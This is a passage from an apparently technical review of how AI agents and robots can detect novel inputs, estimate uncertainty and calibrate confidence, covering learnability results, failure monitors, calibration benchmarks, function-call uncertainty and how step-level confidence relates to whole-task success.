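A language model assigns a probability to any text, which makes density look easier to measure, but that probability depends heavily on wording. A routine request is improbable if it is badly spelled, and a fluent one may be quite probable even when the agent can't do what it asks. Similarly, image models sometimes rate unfamiliar pictures as more probable than familiar ones. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) reviews a dispute about the cause. Some researchers blame low-level features that many kinds of picture share, and others blame errors in the estimated probabilities.

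A third explanation is that the most probable inputs are not always typical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads, but anyone who saw it would suspect a different coin. A density threshold would accept that sequence, but a typicality test would flag it.

### Can a detector work in principle?

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, examined whether any algorithm can learn to detect novelty from familiar examples alone. They call the task learnable if some algorithm's error approaches the best achievable error as examples accumulate, for every pairing D of familiar and novel inputs in a given collection:

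E[R_D(A(S))] − inf R_D(h) ≤ ε(n), where ε(n) → 0

S is a sample of n familiar examples, and A(S) is the detector that the algorithm builds from them. R_D is a detector's average loss on a mixture of familiar and novel inputs, and the infimum is the lowest such loss that any available detector h could reach.

If the collection contains every possible pairing, the task is not learnable, because ordinary and novel inputs can overlap. Suppose half of an airline's ordinary customers and half of a new kind of fraudster send the same message, "please cancel my booking". The best detector lets the message through if the fraudsters are rare and raises an alarm if they are common. A detector cannot learn which policy is right from training data that contains no fraudsters, however much of it there is.

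Even when overlap is ruled out, detection remains difficult because any finite set of examples leaves gaps where novel inputs can lie. For standard neural networks, Fang and colleagues prove that detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital inputs always meet this condition, but there can be far too many to cover with examples. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10^4,699 different messages of 1,000 words. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), a longer version of the paper, proves similar impossibility results for AUROC. In both versions, Fang and colleagues conclude that one algorithm should not be expected to work everywhere.

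The more encouraging results assume a gap between familiar and novel inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) explain why this helps in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. If every novel input is more than some known distance τ from every familiar one, a detector can accept whatever lies within τ of a familiar example and flag the rest. It will never accept a novel input, and its false alarms will become rarer as examples fill in the familiar region. They also prove that ruling out overlap without requiring a gap does not guarantee that a detector can be learned, even under a looser definition of learning that sets no fixed limit on the number of examples. This result disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. They suggest that detectors do well in practice because real data and benchmarks have properties, such as gaps, that make detection easier.

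An agent's tasks probably do not have such gaps. "Economy" and "basic economy" differ by one word, which determines whether the agent can swap a flight or has to cancel it. A good internal representation might place the two tickets far apart, but only if the model has learned that the difference matters.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that models often have no reason to learn the features that distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. They trained a small network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then gave it pictures of dogs. Its representations of dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of cats, and Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. The network had learned features that distinguish cats from trucks,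 and dogs share most of those features.

Scores based on uncertainty have a different flaw, which is that a classifier may be unsure about a familiar kind of picture because it contains two objects, yet sure about an unfamiliar kind. Li and colleagues tested detectors across 14 image models, setting the threshold so that they accepted 95% of familiar images. At that threshold, detectors based on logits accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average.

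Better density models do not solve the problem either. In one of their examples, familiar data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and novel data one with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A density model with the correct mean of 0 achieves an AUROC of about 0.86. A model with an incorrect mean far below zero achieves 0.92, because it scores larger numbers as more novel. That model would perform very badly if the novel data had a mean of −2. The example illustrates Fang and colleagues' conclusion, since the best detector depends on where the novel data will fall.

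Novelty detection improves slowly as models get larger. Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar images, although a real detector would not have the unfamiliar ones in advance. Even with features from a model pretrained on internet-scale data, the classifier fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC on a difficult benchmark. Adding an "anything else" class works only if its training examples resemble the unfamiliar inputs that turn up later. A network that learned this class from cups and skyscrapers recognised bottles and cans as novel, but not hamsters and mice.

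At least some poor results come from flawed tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) accepts the conceptual argument but found that one benchmark had put a class from the model's training data into the "novel" set. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911.

A more basic reply, which follows from Guérin and colleagues' work, is that if the purpose is to prevent errors, doubt about the answer may be a better thing to measure than novelty. In their language example, Li and colleagues took a model that judges with 96.3% accuracy whether one sentence follows from another, and tested it on sentences from a second dataset. Uncertainty scores missed over 95% of these sentences, which counts as a serious failure to detect novelty. But the second dataset poses the same task, so the model may well have judged most of the missed sentences correctly, in which case an operator would not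 have wanted them flagged.

Li and colleagues are right that nobody should use one of these detectors as a general alarm for the unknown, but the scores may still be useful. A company can test whether a score predicts its own agent's failures, on familiar and unfamiliar tasks together, as *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) recommends for classifiers. Testing against failures matters because Guérin and colleagues found that comparing monitors by how well they detect novelty does not identify the one that best detects errors.

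### Monitors for robots

Robots often repeat the same task many times, so their developers can collect successful runs as a reference set. Much recent work is on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements.

*SAFECAST* (2026) builds on SAFE, an earlier method for these models that computes a failure score from the model's internal representation as the robot works and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. SAFE lets the threshold vary over the course of a task and sets it with a statistical technique called conformal prediction. A simpler version with a fixed threshold would take the highest score from each of 99 successful runs and use the 95th lowest as the threshold. A new successful run under the same conditions would then have at most a 5% chance of setting off a false alarm.

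Using whole runs is important because a detector with a false alarm rate of 1% per step would interrupt 87% of successful 200-step runs if the steps were independent.

The guarantee has two major weaknesses. It limits false alarms but not missed failures, so a score that never rises above the threshold satisfies it. It also assumes that new runs resemble the old ones, which novelty undermines. *SAFECAST* tries to reduce the second problem by training and calibrating the detector on deliberately altered versions of its tasks. That should help with changes similar to the alterations, but the example of the hamsters and mice suggests it may not help with others.

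Some monitors rely less on a reference set. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, a monitor for robots whose software can generate several different movements for the same situation. A robot may be able to reach around a cup from either side, so variation alone doesn't indicate a problem, but switching sides halfway can cause a collision. Sentinel checks whether the robot's planned actions stay consistent over time and whether the task is making progress. A similar check might catch a booking agent that keeps alternating between a Friday flight and a Saturday one, but it would not catch an agent that consistently pursues the wrong flight.

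*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes checking whether an aircraft-landing model's representation of an image contains the features its predictions normally depend on, and discarding the prediction if they are missing. This is closer to measuring ability than novelty. It could catch a confident prediction made without those features, even when the image looks like an ordinary runway.

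A monitor also needs to warn of a failure before it happens, since recognising a dropped glass is too late. *ReAP* (2026) moves from recognising failures in images to predicting the risk of the action the robot is about to take. Software agents similarly need to predict the risk of a cancellation before they make it.

### An irregular envelope

Distance-based detectors make most sense if an agent is reliable near the tasks it has mastered and gradually less reliable further away. Current models don't behave like this. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions meant to be easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants that require the same skill.

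Each model attempted every question six times, without tools. Kelly and colleagues used these attempts to estimate the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers out of 16. The last column below, which is not from their paper, shows what that chance would be, based on single-try accuracy, if every attempt were equally likely to fail and independent of the others.

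| Model | Correct on a single try | All 16 correct | All 16, if errors were spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

The top five models average 85.8% on the stricter measure. Part of the drop from single-try accuracy is arithmetic, since sixteen attempts offer sixteen chances to fail. But the models do much better than they would if their errors were spread evenly, because the errors are concentrated on particular questions.

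GPT-6.2 Astra is the clearest case. Its chance of getting a question right at least once in four tries is 97.9%, hardly better than its chance on a single try. It fails about 11 of the 544 questions practically every time and almost never fails the others, so methods that look for disagreement between repeated answers would catch few of its mistakes. Weaker models are less consistent. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the stricter measure comes from questions that a model always fails, and the rest from questions it sometimes fails.

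Models also often fail one question while correctly answering others in the same family. Among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the families with any error have errors on only one of the four questions. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. The models answered that variant wrong in 78 of 108 attempts, but gave only 11 wrong answers on the other three questions combined. A detector that measured similarity to tasks the model can do would probably have classified that variant as within the model's competence.

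People's intuitions about difficulty don't help much in finding these holes. Across categories of question, human and model accuracy are negatively correlated (−0.64). People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, while counting objects was easy for people but not for the models. Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers. In another 8%, the model answered the well-known version of a puzzle and ignored a changed detail, or accepted a false premise. These are small but clear cases of undetected novelty, in which the question resembled a familiar one so closely that the model gave the familiar answer.

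Kelly and colleagues also checked whether the models expressed any doubt when they answered incorrectly. Anthropic's models hedged on 39% of the questions they failed, Google's on 14% and OpenAI's on 7%. Without the hedging rate for correct answers, we cannot tell whether the hedging was a useful warning or a habit.

The results exaggerate how often models fail on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier group had got wrong. The claim that the questions are easy for people also needs qualifying. Individual people answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, but only after the removal of those that too many had failed, and nobody measured whether they could get 16 out of 16. If their errors were spread evenly, they would get all 16 right about a fifth of the time. However, selecting hard cases doesn't explain why a model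 fails one question and reliably answers its three near-twins.

### The freeway closures

The three Waymo cars that prompted California's freeway ban entered the construction closure on Route 101 on November 5, 2026, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* also mentions a video of a Waymo car trying to pass a police traffic break. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all its markets.

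These facts establish what the cars did, but undetected novelty is an inferred explanation. Cones, barriers and lane markings are familiar objects, but their arrangement varies between closures, and a car approaching at freeway speed has little time to interpret them. If the software mistook a closed lane for an open one, it made the same kind of mistake as the network that mistook dogs for cats, and it would have given no warning.

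Other explanations fit equally well. A car might have recognised the closure but planned a bad route around it, relied on a map that omitted it, or asked a remote worker and received poor advice. A better novelty detector would not fix any of these problems. The three cars are also not three independent pieces of evidence for novelty, since they presumably ran much the same software and met the same closure.

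The designers had known since the incidents in May that freeway construction was a weak point, so closures were not new to them. Until someone shows that this closure had an unusual layout, it is better described as "familiar yet beyond the agent" than as "novel".

The traffic break, in which a patrol car drives slowly in front of traffic to hold it back, is a better candidate for novelty. A police car, a slow vehicle and an empty road ahead are each ordinary. Overtaking a slow vehicle is usually correct, but it is wrong during a traffic break. This too is a guess about how the software interpreted the scene.

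The cars' logs could help engineers locate the fault. If a car slowed, requested help or recorded a rising anomaly score before it entered the closure, part of the system had detected the problem and the decision that followed was wrong. If every score was normal when the car drove in, the monitor failed, and engineers would still have to find out whether the scene was new or a familiar one that the car had never handled well.

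## Uncertainty: how an agent can estimate that it is wrong

An uncertainty estimator scores how likely an agent's answer is to be wrong. It examines the answer itself, unlike a novelty detector, which examines the situation. Most of the evidence on estimators for language models comes from questions with a single right answer, and only some of it applies to actions.

### Uncertainty in the task and in the agent

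Suppose the traveller writes "move me to the Friday flight" and there are two flights on Friday. The agent should ask which one the traveller means, because knowing more about airlines would not help. Researchers call this uncertainty aleatoric, meaning that it lies in the task itself. If the agent doesn't know whether the airline refunds seat fees, its uncertainty is epistemic, and it should look up the policy. If a single score merges the two kinds, the agent can't use it to decide whether to ask the traveller or look up the answer, as Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*.

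Neither kind of uncertainty is the same as novelty. The outcome of a coin toss is uncertain even though coin tosses are familiar, and a network in a novel situation can mistake a dog for a cat with high confidence.

The usual way to separate the two kinds is to ask several models the same question. Entropy, H = −Σ p ln p, measures how spread out a set of probabilities is, in units called nats. Then:

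H(average prediction) = average H(prediction) + disagreement between models

If two models each give a 50% chance of rain, their average prediction has an entropy of 0.69 nats, all of it aleatoric. If one gives a 100% chance and the other gives 0%, the average and its entropy are the same, but all of the uncertainty is epistemic because at least one model must be wrong. With only one model, the disagreement term is zero, so the formula counts all the uncertainty as aleatoric, even when the model lacks relevant information.

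Whether uncertainty is reducible also depends on what the agent can do next. Errors from an unreliable search tool look like irreducible noise until the agent runs the search again, and the agent can find out which Friday flight the traveller means by asking.

### How the estimators work

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each a probability. The estimators that need the least computation combine these probabilities. Suppose a cancellation command has 20 tokens, of which 19 have a probability of 99.9% and one, a digit in the booking number, has 60%. The product is 59% and the lowest probability is 60%, but the average (strictly, the geometric mean) is 97%, which hides the doubtful digit. In ordinary prose, the product can be tiny for a long correct answer merely because there are so many ways to word it.

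A variant avoids this by showing the model its finished answer and asking whether it is correct. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) compute confidence as P(Yes) ÷ (P(Yes) + P(No)), where P(Yes) and P(No) are the probabilities that the first token of the model's reply is "Yes" or "No". If "Yes" has a probability of 0.45 and "No" has 0.15, the confidence is 75%.

Many companies do not expose token probabilities to customers, but anyone can ask a model to state its confidence, for example as "85%". The model generates this number like any other text, so it can produce one without assessing its answer, much as people say they are "pretty sure" out of habit.

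Another approach is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. The simplest measure of agreement is the share of samples that give the most common answer. This approach also works on any model, but ten samples take about ten times as much compute as one, and a single sample from a reasoning model can run to tens of thousands of tokens.

A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's internal activations to estimate whether its answer is right. To train one, researchers collect a few thousand answers, label them right or wrong, and record the network's activations as it produced each one. Running the probe takes almost no compute, so an agent could use it at every step. However, the method requires access to the model's internals and labelled examples that resemble the work the agent will do.

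An ensemble estimates epistemic uncertainty by measuring how much the answers of several separately trained models disagree. Training many large models is too expensive, so researchers usually train several small add-ons, called adapters, for a single model. Lin and colleagues note that the ensemble's estimate doesn't cover uncertainty introduced by tools. Models trained on similar data can also share mistakes. Most of the models Kelly and colleagues tested made the same mistake on one spatial puzzle, and an ensemble of them would give that wrong answer with high confidence.

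| Estimator | Access needed | Added cost per answer | Typical blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Token probabilities | Almost none | Doubt about wording looks like doubt about content |
| Self-evaluation (yes or no) | Token probabilities | One short query | The model repeats its mistake when checking |
| Stated confidence | Text only | A few tokens | Habitual high numbers |
| Agreement among samples | Text only | One full run per extra sample | Mistakes the model makes every time |
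| Probe | Internal activations and labelled answers | Almost none after training | Tasks unlike the labelled ones |
| Ensemble | Several models or adapters | One run per extra member, plus training | Mistakes that all members share |

### Semantic entropy

Counting agreement is easy when the answer is a letter or a number. For free text, the program first has to group the answers by meaning. Semantic entropy does this by using a second model to check whether two answers imply each other. If they do, they go into the same group.

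Suppose an engineer asks a model ten times when the last flight to Boston leaves. Six answers mean 6 pm in various wordings, three mean 8 pm and one means 9 pm. The entropy of the groups is:

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

Three equally common meanings would score 1.10, and ten different meanings would score 2.30. Without the grouping step, ten different wordings of "6 pm" would also score 2.30, so the model would appear uncertain even though its answers all meant the same thing.

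If all ten answers mean 6 pm, the only group has a share of 1, and since ln 1 = 0 the entropy is zero. This is so even if the airline moved the flight to 5 pm last month. Nothing in the formula refers to the actual timetable. A model that makes the same mistake every time therefore gets the best possible score, and taking a hundred samples would not change it. (More samples do help with rarer alternatives. An answer that the model gives 10% of the time fails to appear in ten samples about 35% of the time.)

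*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, with five samples per question. The AUROC was 0.58, not far above chance. Models learn popular errors from text written by people who believe them, then repeat those errors consistently across samples. GPT-6.2 Astra's errors, which are few but repeatable, suggest that the newest models may be more prone to this problem than older ones.

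### Which estimator ranks answers best?

*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) compares stated confidence with agreement on 17 sets of questions, from school mathematics to law. It tests three mid-sized open models that reason at length before answering. The combined score is the plain average of the vote share and the stated confidence. The table gives AUROC, averaged over models and tasks.

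| Estimator | Samples | Mathematics | Science and engineering | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Agreement | 2 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Both combined | 2 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Both combined | 8 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.77 |

Combining vote share and stated confidence over two samples works better than using either score alone over eight. A likely reason is that the vote share from two samples can only be 50% or 100%, which leaves most pairs of questions tied, and stated confidence breaks the ties. The two scores also have different weaknesses, since a model can repeat an answer while stating low confidence in it. When a second run is practical, combining the scores looks like the best use of compute among methods that need only text.

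Stated confidence does much worse in some other settings. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found it among the weakest estimators for models that answer questions about images, because 80.7% of the readable replies gave the maximum confidence whether or not the answer was right. Methods that compare the meanings of sampled answers were the most consistent, and one of them had the best AUROC for 11 of the 12 models.

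Semantic entropy isn't a safe default either. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) reports that its AUROC is 0.70 on one dataset and 0.46 on another. A value below 0.5 means wrong answers tended to look more certain than right ones. These results don't support any general ranking of methods, so a developer has to compare them on the agent's own tasks.

### What later training does to confidence

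In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported that large language models were roughly calibrated on multiple-choice questions and could often judge whether their own answers were right. In 2024 Farquhar and colleagues showed in *Nature* that semantic entropy could detect some fabricated answers. Both results describe an earlier generation of models. Developers now train models much more heavily after the initial text-prediction stage, both to win human approval and to solve problems through long reasoning, and this training affects the models' confidence.

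*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains why calibration appears. Suppose a model puts 70% of its probability on one meaning in cases where that meaning is right only 60% of the time. Shifting some probability away would make the model better at predicting text, so initial training should find this easy improvement and remove the error. The explanation works only if the model can tell, before writing its first word, how its possible answers will be distributed, though it need not know which one is correct. The paper formally proves part of the argument and leaves the rest as conjecture.

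They tested it in more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, sampling 50 answers to each question from two mathematics and two trivia datasets. Nearly all models with only the initial training, including the small ones, were well calibrated when they answered directly. After further training, models were often poorly calibrated, usually because they were overconfident. In one family of models, calibration stayed fairly good after training on example answers, but adding a stage of training on human-style preferences between answers made it much worse.

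Reasoning before answering also disrupted calibration on mathematics, making models that had only been pretrained underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it led by only a small margin because different chains of reasoning went wrong in different places.

Xie and colleagues further trained the same small model, Qwen3-4B, on the same data in three ways. Supervised tuning trains the model to imitate correct answers. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, generates several answers and reinforces those that score above the group's average. DPO trains on pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows averages across seven datasets, and the calibration gap is what most papers call expected calibration error.

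| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| After supervised tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Their abstract states that GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable, but the table shows this only for DPO, and only in AUROC. GRPO left discrimination unchanged and slightly narrowed the calibration gap. The comparison isn't a clean test of whether reinforcement learning does harm, because the released model had already been through it. It does show that supervised tuning can repair much of the damage with few resources. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) provides better evidence of the harm. It tracked small mathematics models during GRPO and found that discrimination got steadily worse as accuracy rose.

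A plausible cause is that the reward usually depends only on whether the answer is right, so nothing discourages false certainty. (Grading that rewards guessing has a similar effect on whether models answer at all.) One remedy adds a penalty for miscalibration. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the formula:

R = z − (c − z)²

Here z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. A model with a 60% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.36 if it states 60% confidence, but only 0.20 if it states 100%. Whatever its chance of being right, the model gets the highest average reward by stating that chance as its confidence.

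However, the model can learn only from the confidence values it happens to produce. If it always outputs 95%, it cannot learn that 60% would have received a higher reward. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* also reports that training with this reward pushed models' confidence towards the extremes. That paper proposes a competing method, so other researchers should repeat the comparison.

Reasoning does not seem to make stated confidence less reliable, as it does agreement between repeated answers. ConfidenceBench, a test of 200 private multiple-choice questions by ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), included GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort. Its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at standard and 0.121 at high. Some of that improvement may come from higher accuracy. With the token budget held fixed, Del and colleagues found that long reasoning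 weakened agreement as a signal while stated confidence stayed strong. Presumably, when a model tries and discards several approaches within one run, less of that variation appears between runs, and the model can take it into account when stating its confidence.

### How well calibrated are current models?

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered study of 11 models from 2025 and earlier. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. Like people, they were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. This pattern could arise if confidence responds only weakly to difficulty, since it would then be too high when accuracy is low and too low when accuracy is high.

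One test isolates uncertainty inherent in the task. A model receives a person's sex and current age, guesses their age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Nobody can know the answer, but official life tables supply the true probability. For the one-year margin, the models stated 34% on average, when the true figure was under 10%. Over all margins, reasoning models had a calibration gap of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the others. The reasoning models were also generally stronger, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

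On ConfidenceBench, five of the 15 models got worse Brier scores than they would have by guessing at random and stating 25% confidence every time. The best two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.103, about the same as the one volunteer who took the test, who scored 0.105. One person with a minute per question is a weak human baseline, but scores also varied widely between models. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model released at about the same time as the top two, scored 0.367.

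How well calibrated more recent models are depends heavily on the task. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested agents that search for answers and found that GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated, though mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. However, GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy when telling AI-generated portraits from photographs (*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, 2026). *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice science questions but overconfident when they had to predict dates.

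So it makes little sense to describe a model as well or badly calibrated without naming the task. Correcting GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence using the search results would mean subtracting about 16 points, which would make it underconfident about portraits.

### From answers to actions

An agent's riskiest outputs are commands, such as function calls. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (Ye, Aichberger and colleagues, 2026) tested uncertainty estimators on 1,000 requests that a model could meet by calling the right functions with the right arguments, using eight small open models and ten samples per request. The product of token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.76, semantic entropy 0.72 and self-evaluation 0.68. *ReDAct* (2026) found a similar order for single agent steps, with 0.71 for average token entropy and 0.67 for semantic entropy, although another language model labeled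 the steps right or wrong.

The extra samples add little because commands leave the model few choices. The average token in Ye and colleagues' function calls had a probability of 0.97, compared with 0.71 in answers to ordinary questions. In one case, a model searching for a sculpture wrongly added an argument for the year, 1882. All its samples contained the same mistake, so semantic entropy gave no sign of uncertainty. But the word "year" had a lower probability than the tokens around it, which lowers the product of the token probabilities.

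A more basic problem is deciding when two actions are the same. Semantic entropy uses a model to judge whether sentences imply each other, and for function calls this worked substantially worse than checking whether the text was identical. "Cancel the booking for 4 December" and "cancel the booking for 14 December" are nearly the same sentence, but carrying out the wrong one could leave someone stranded. Different text can also produce the same result, as in Lin and colleagues' example of two differently written database queries. They add that identical calls can have different effects if the environment changes between them, such as when the last seat sells.

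Ye and colleagues got a modest improvement, from 0.72 to 0.74, by comparing the parsed structure of commands so that the order of arguments didn't matter. How much detail to compare depends on the tools. *GraphACM* (2026) compared actions with and without their arguments when predicting whether an agent would succeed. Including arguments helped in a simulated household, where about half of all steps are "go to" and differ only in their destination. In an environment with around 200 specialised functions, function names alone did slightly better.

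Even a perfect rule for grouping actions would not account for their consequences. Suppose nine of ten sampled actions are "search for flights" and the tenth is "cancel the reservation". The entropy is 0.33 nats, the same as if the tenth action were a flight search sorted by price. The agent should treat these cases very differently, so someone has to specify which differences matter and how much. For example, a booking number has to match exactly, but sort order can be ignored. The agent must also draw its samples before it executes anything, because some actions, such as cancelling a reservation, can't be repeated to compare the results.

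These comparisons used small models whose token probabilities anyone can read. The strongest commercial agents may behave differently, and their customers can often estimate uncertainty only from the agent's stated confidence and repeated sampling.

### Do models know what they know?

The best evidence in favour is that calibration arises without anyone training for it. Nakkiran and colleagues found it in nearly every model that had only the initial training and answered directly, so luck or clever prompting is unlikely to explain it. *The Confidence Manifold* also reports that probes scored between 0.77 and 0.92 on the same misconception questions where semantic entropy scored 0.58. This suggests that the network's internal activations distinguished true answers from false ones even though its sampled answers hardly did.

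It is less clear that the model itself knows when it is wrong. The probe learned from labels the model never had, and it may have learned which kinds of question the model tends to fail, much as a teacher can predict mistakes that a pupil doesn't notice. Lin and colleagues searched the literature and found no study of whether a probe trained on factual questions can recognise an agent's wrong tool calls.

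By contrast, *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six frontier models to identify the author of a text by age. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the answer was right or tended to be higher when the answer was wrong. Average confidence differed reliably between models, so stated confidence was a better clue to which model had answered than to whether the answer was right. The task is strange, and if the texts contained few real clues, there may have been little for any estimator to detect. Even then, a model that understood its limits would have stated low confidence throughout.

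The hardest test so far used open problems in mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to estimate its chance for each. They removed 13 that were already solved or badly posed and had it attempt the other 87. Its estimates implied that it would settle about 54, but it settled 9, a calibration gap of 0.51. The estimates still ranked the problems better than chance (AUROC 0.71), and it settled those it rated at 75% or higher about three times as often as the others.

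Solving nine conjectures would have been extraordinary even a year earlier, but the model had forecast six times as many. The study's design probably exaggerates this overconfidence, because the model picked the conjectures it considered most promising from a large pool, and picking this way tends to select items whose chances were overestimated. The ranking result is also uncertain. With only nine successes, a standard approximation puts the 95% interval for the AUROC at roughly 0.5 to 0.9.

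The evidence suggests that models usually have some information about which of their answers are wrong, and that ranking answers by confidence is more reliable than relying on the confidence figures the models state. But a ranking that works well across different questions can still fail among several answers to the same question. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) cites work showing that methods with good overall calibration often do poorly at telling right from wrong answers to a single question. An agent has to make that distinction when it chooses between two plans for the same traveller.

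If an agent's confidence estimates rank its answers correctly, an operator can use past outcomes to correct the numbers. But the correction for GPT-5.6 Sol differs between searching, judging portraits and proving theorems, so it has to be based on outcomes from the same kind of task. If the agent has never attempted that kind of task, only the uncorrected estimate is available.

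## From confidence in one step to the reliability of a whole task

Suppose a booking agent needs twenty steps to move a traveller to a later flight, and each step has a 99% chance of going right. If the steps are independent, the chance that all twenty go right is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. A monitor could multiply the agent's confidence in each step as it works and raise an alarm when the product gets too low. But the product can greatly overestimate or underestimate the chance that the whole task succeeds.

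### Why step confidences don't multiply

Small errors in confidence compound, even when few people would notice them in a single step. If an agent states 99% confidence in each of twenty steps but gets each one right only 97% of the time, its stated confidence implies an 82% chance of getting through all twenty, while the true chance is 54%.

The product of the step confidences can also be wrong when each confidence is perfectly calibrated, because the steps may depend on each other. Lin and colleagues show this with a coin. Suppose a task has two steps, and both succeed if a single flip lands heads and fail if it lands tails. Each step succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 50% is calibrated. The product is 25%, but the task succeeds 50% of the time. If instead the first step succeeds on heads and the second on tails, the confidences are still calibrated and the product is still 25%,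 but the task never succeeds.

For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂, the exact answer is:

Chance that both succeed = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes. If both steps succeed 90% of the time and ρ is 0.5, the chance that both succeed is 0.855, compared with 0.81 if they were independent. For agents, the correlation is probably usually positive. An agent that misreads the travel date will then search for, describe and book the wrong day, so its errors are concentrated in a few tasks and the others have none. The correlation can be negative if steps compete for a limited resource. For example, an agent that uses most of its tool calls to find the best seat may have too few left to pay for it.

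If each of twenty steps succeeds 99% of the time, the chance of finishing the task without an error can range from 80%, if no two errors fall in the same task, to 99%, if they all fall in the same tasks. Multiplying the step probabilities gives 82%, which is near the bottom of that range. So when steps are this reliable, dependence between errors can make the product much too low but only slightly too high. If the product is far above the actual success rate, the confidence assigned to the individual steps is probably too high.

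### Retries and recovery

The exact probability that a whole task succeeds is the product of the steps' success rates, with each rate measured only among runs in which every earlier step succeeded. In the example above, the second step succeeds 95% of the time after a success and 45% of the time after a failure, which averages out to 90%. The exact probability that both steps succeed is 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855. These rates are hard to measure for later steps, because the rate for step 20 has to come from runs in which the first nineteen steps all succeeded, and such runs become rare as tasks get longer.

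Even this product gives only the chance that no step fails. That equals the chance of completing the task only if a single failed step ruins it, but real agents retry failed calls and correct their mistakes. If the booking agent notices and repairs half of its errors, its chance of success rises from 82% to about 90%. The product would give the chance of completing the task if a step counted as successful whenever the task could still be completed afterwards, but nobody can observe that during the run. For example, cancelling the old ticket looks like a success until the later flights turn out to be full.

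Tran-Truong and Le (2026), whose method Lin and colleagues summarize, allow for retries by modeling the agent as moving between states until it succeeds or fails. Suppose that 80% of attempts at a step work, 15% fail harmlessly and can be retried, and 5% ruin the task. The chance of eventually getting past the step is 0.80 ÷ (1 − 0.15), or 94%. Like the earlier formula for retries, this one overestimates the chance of success for an agent that keeps repeating the same mistake.

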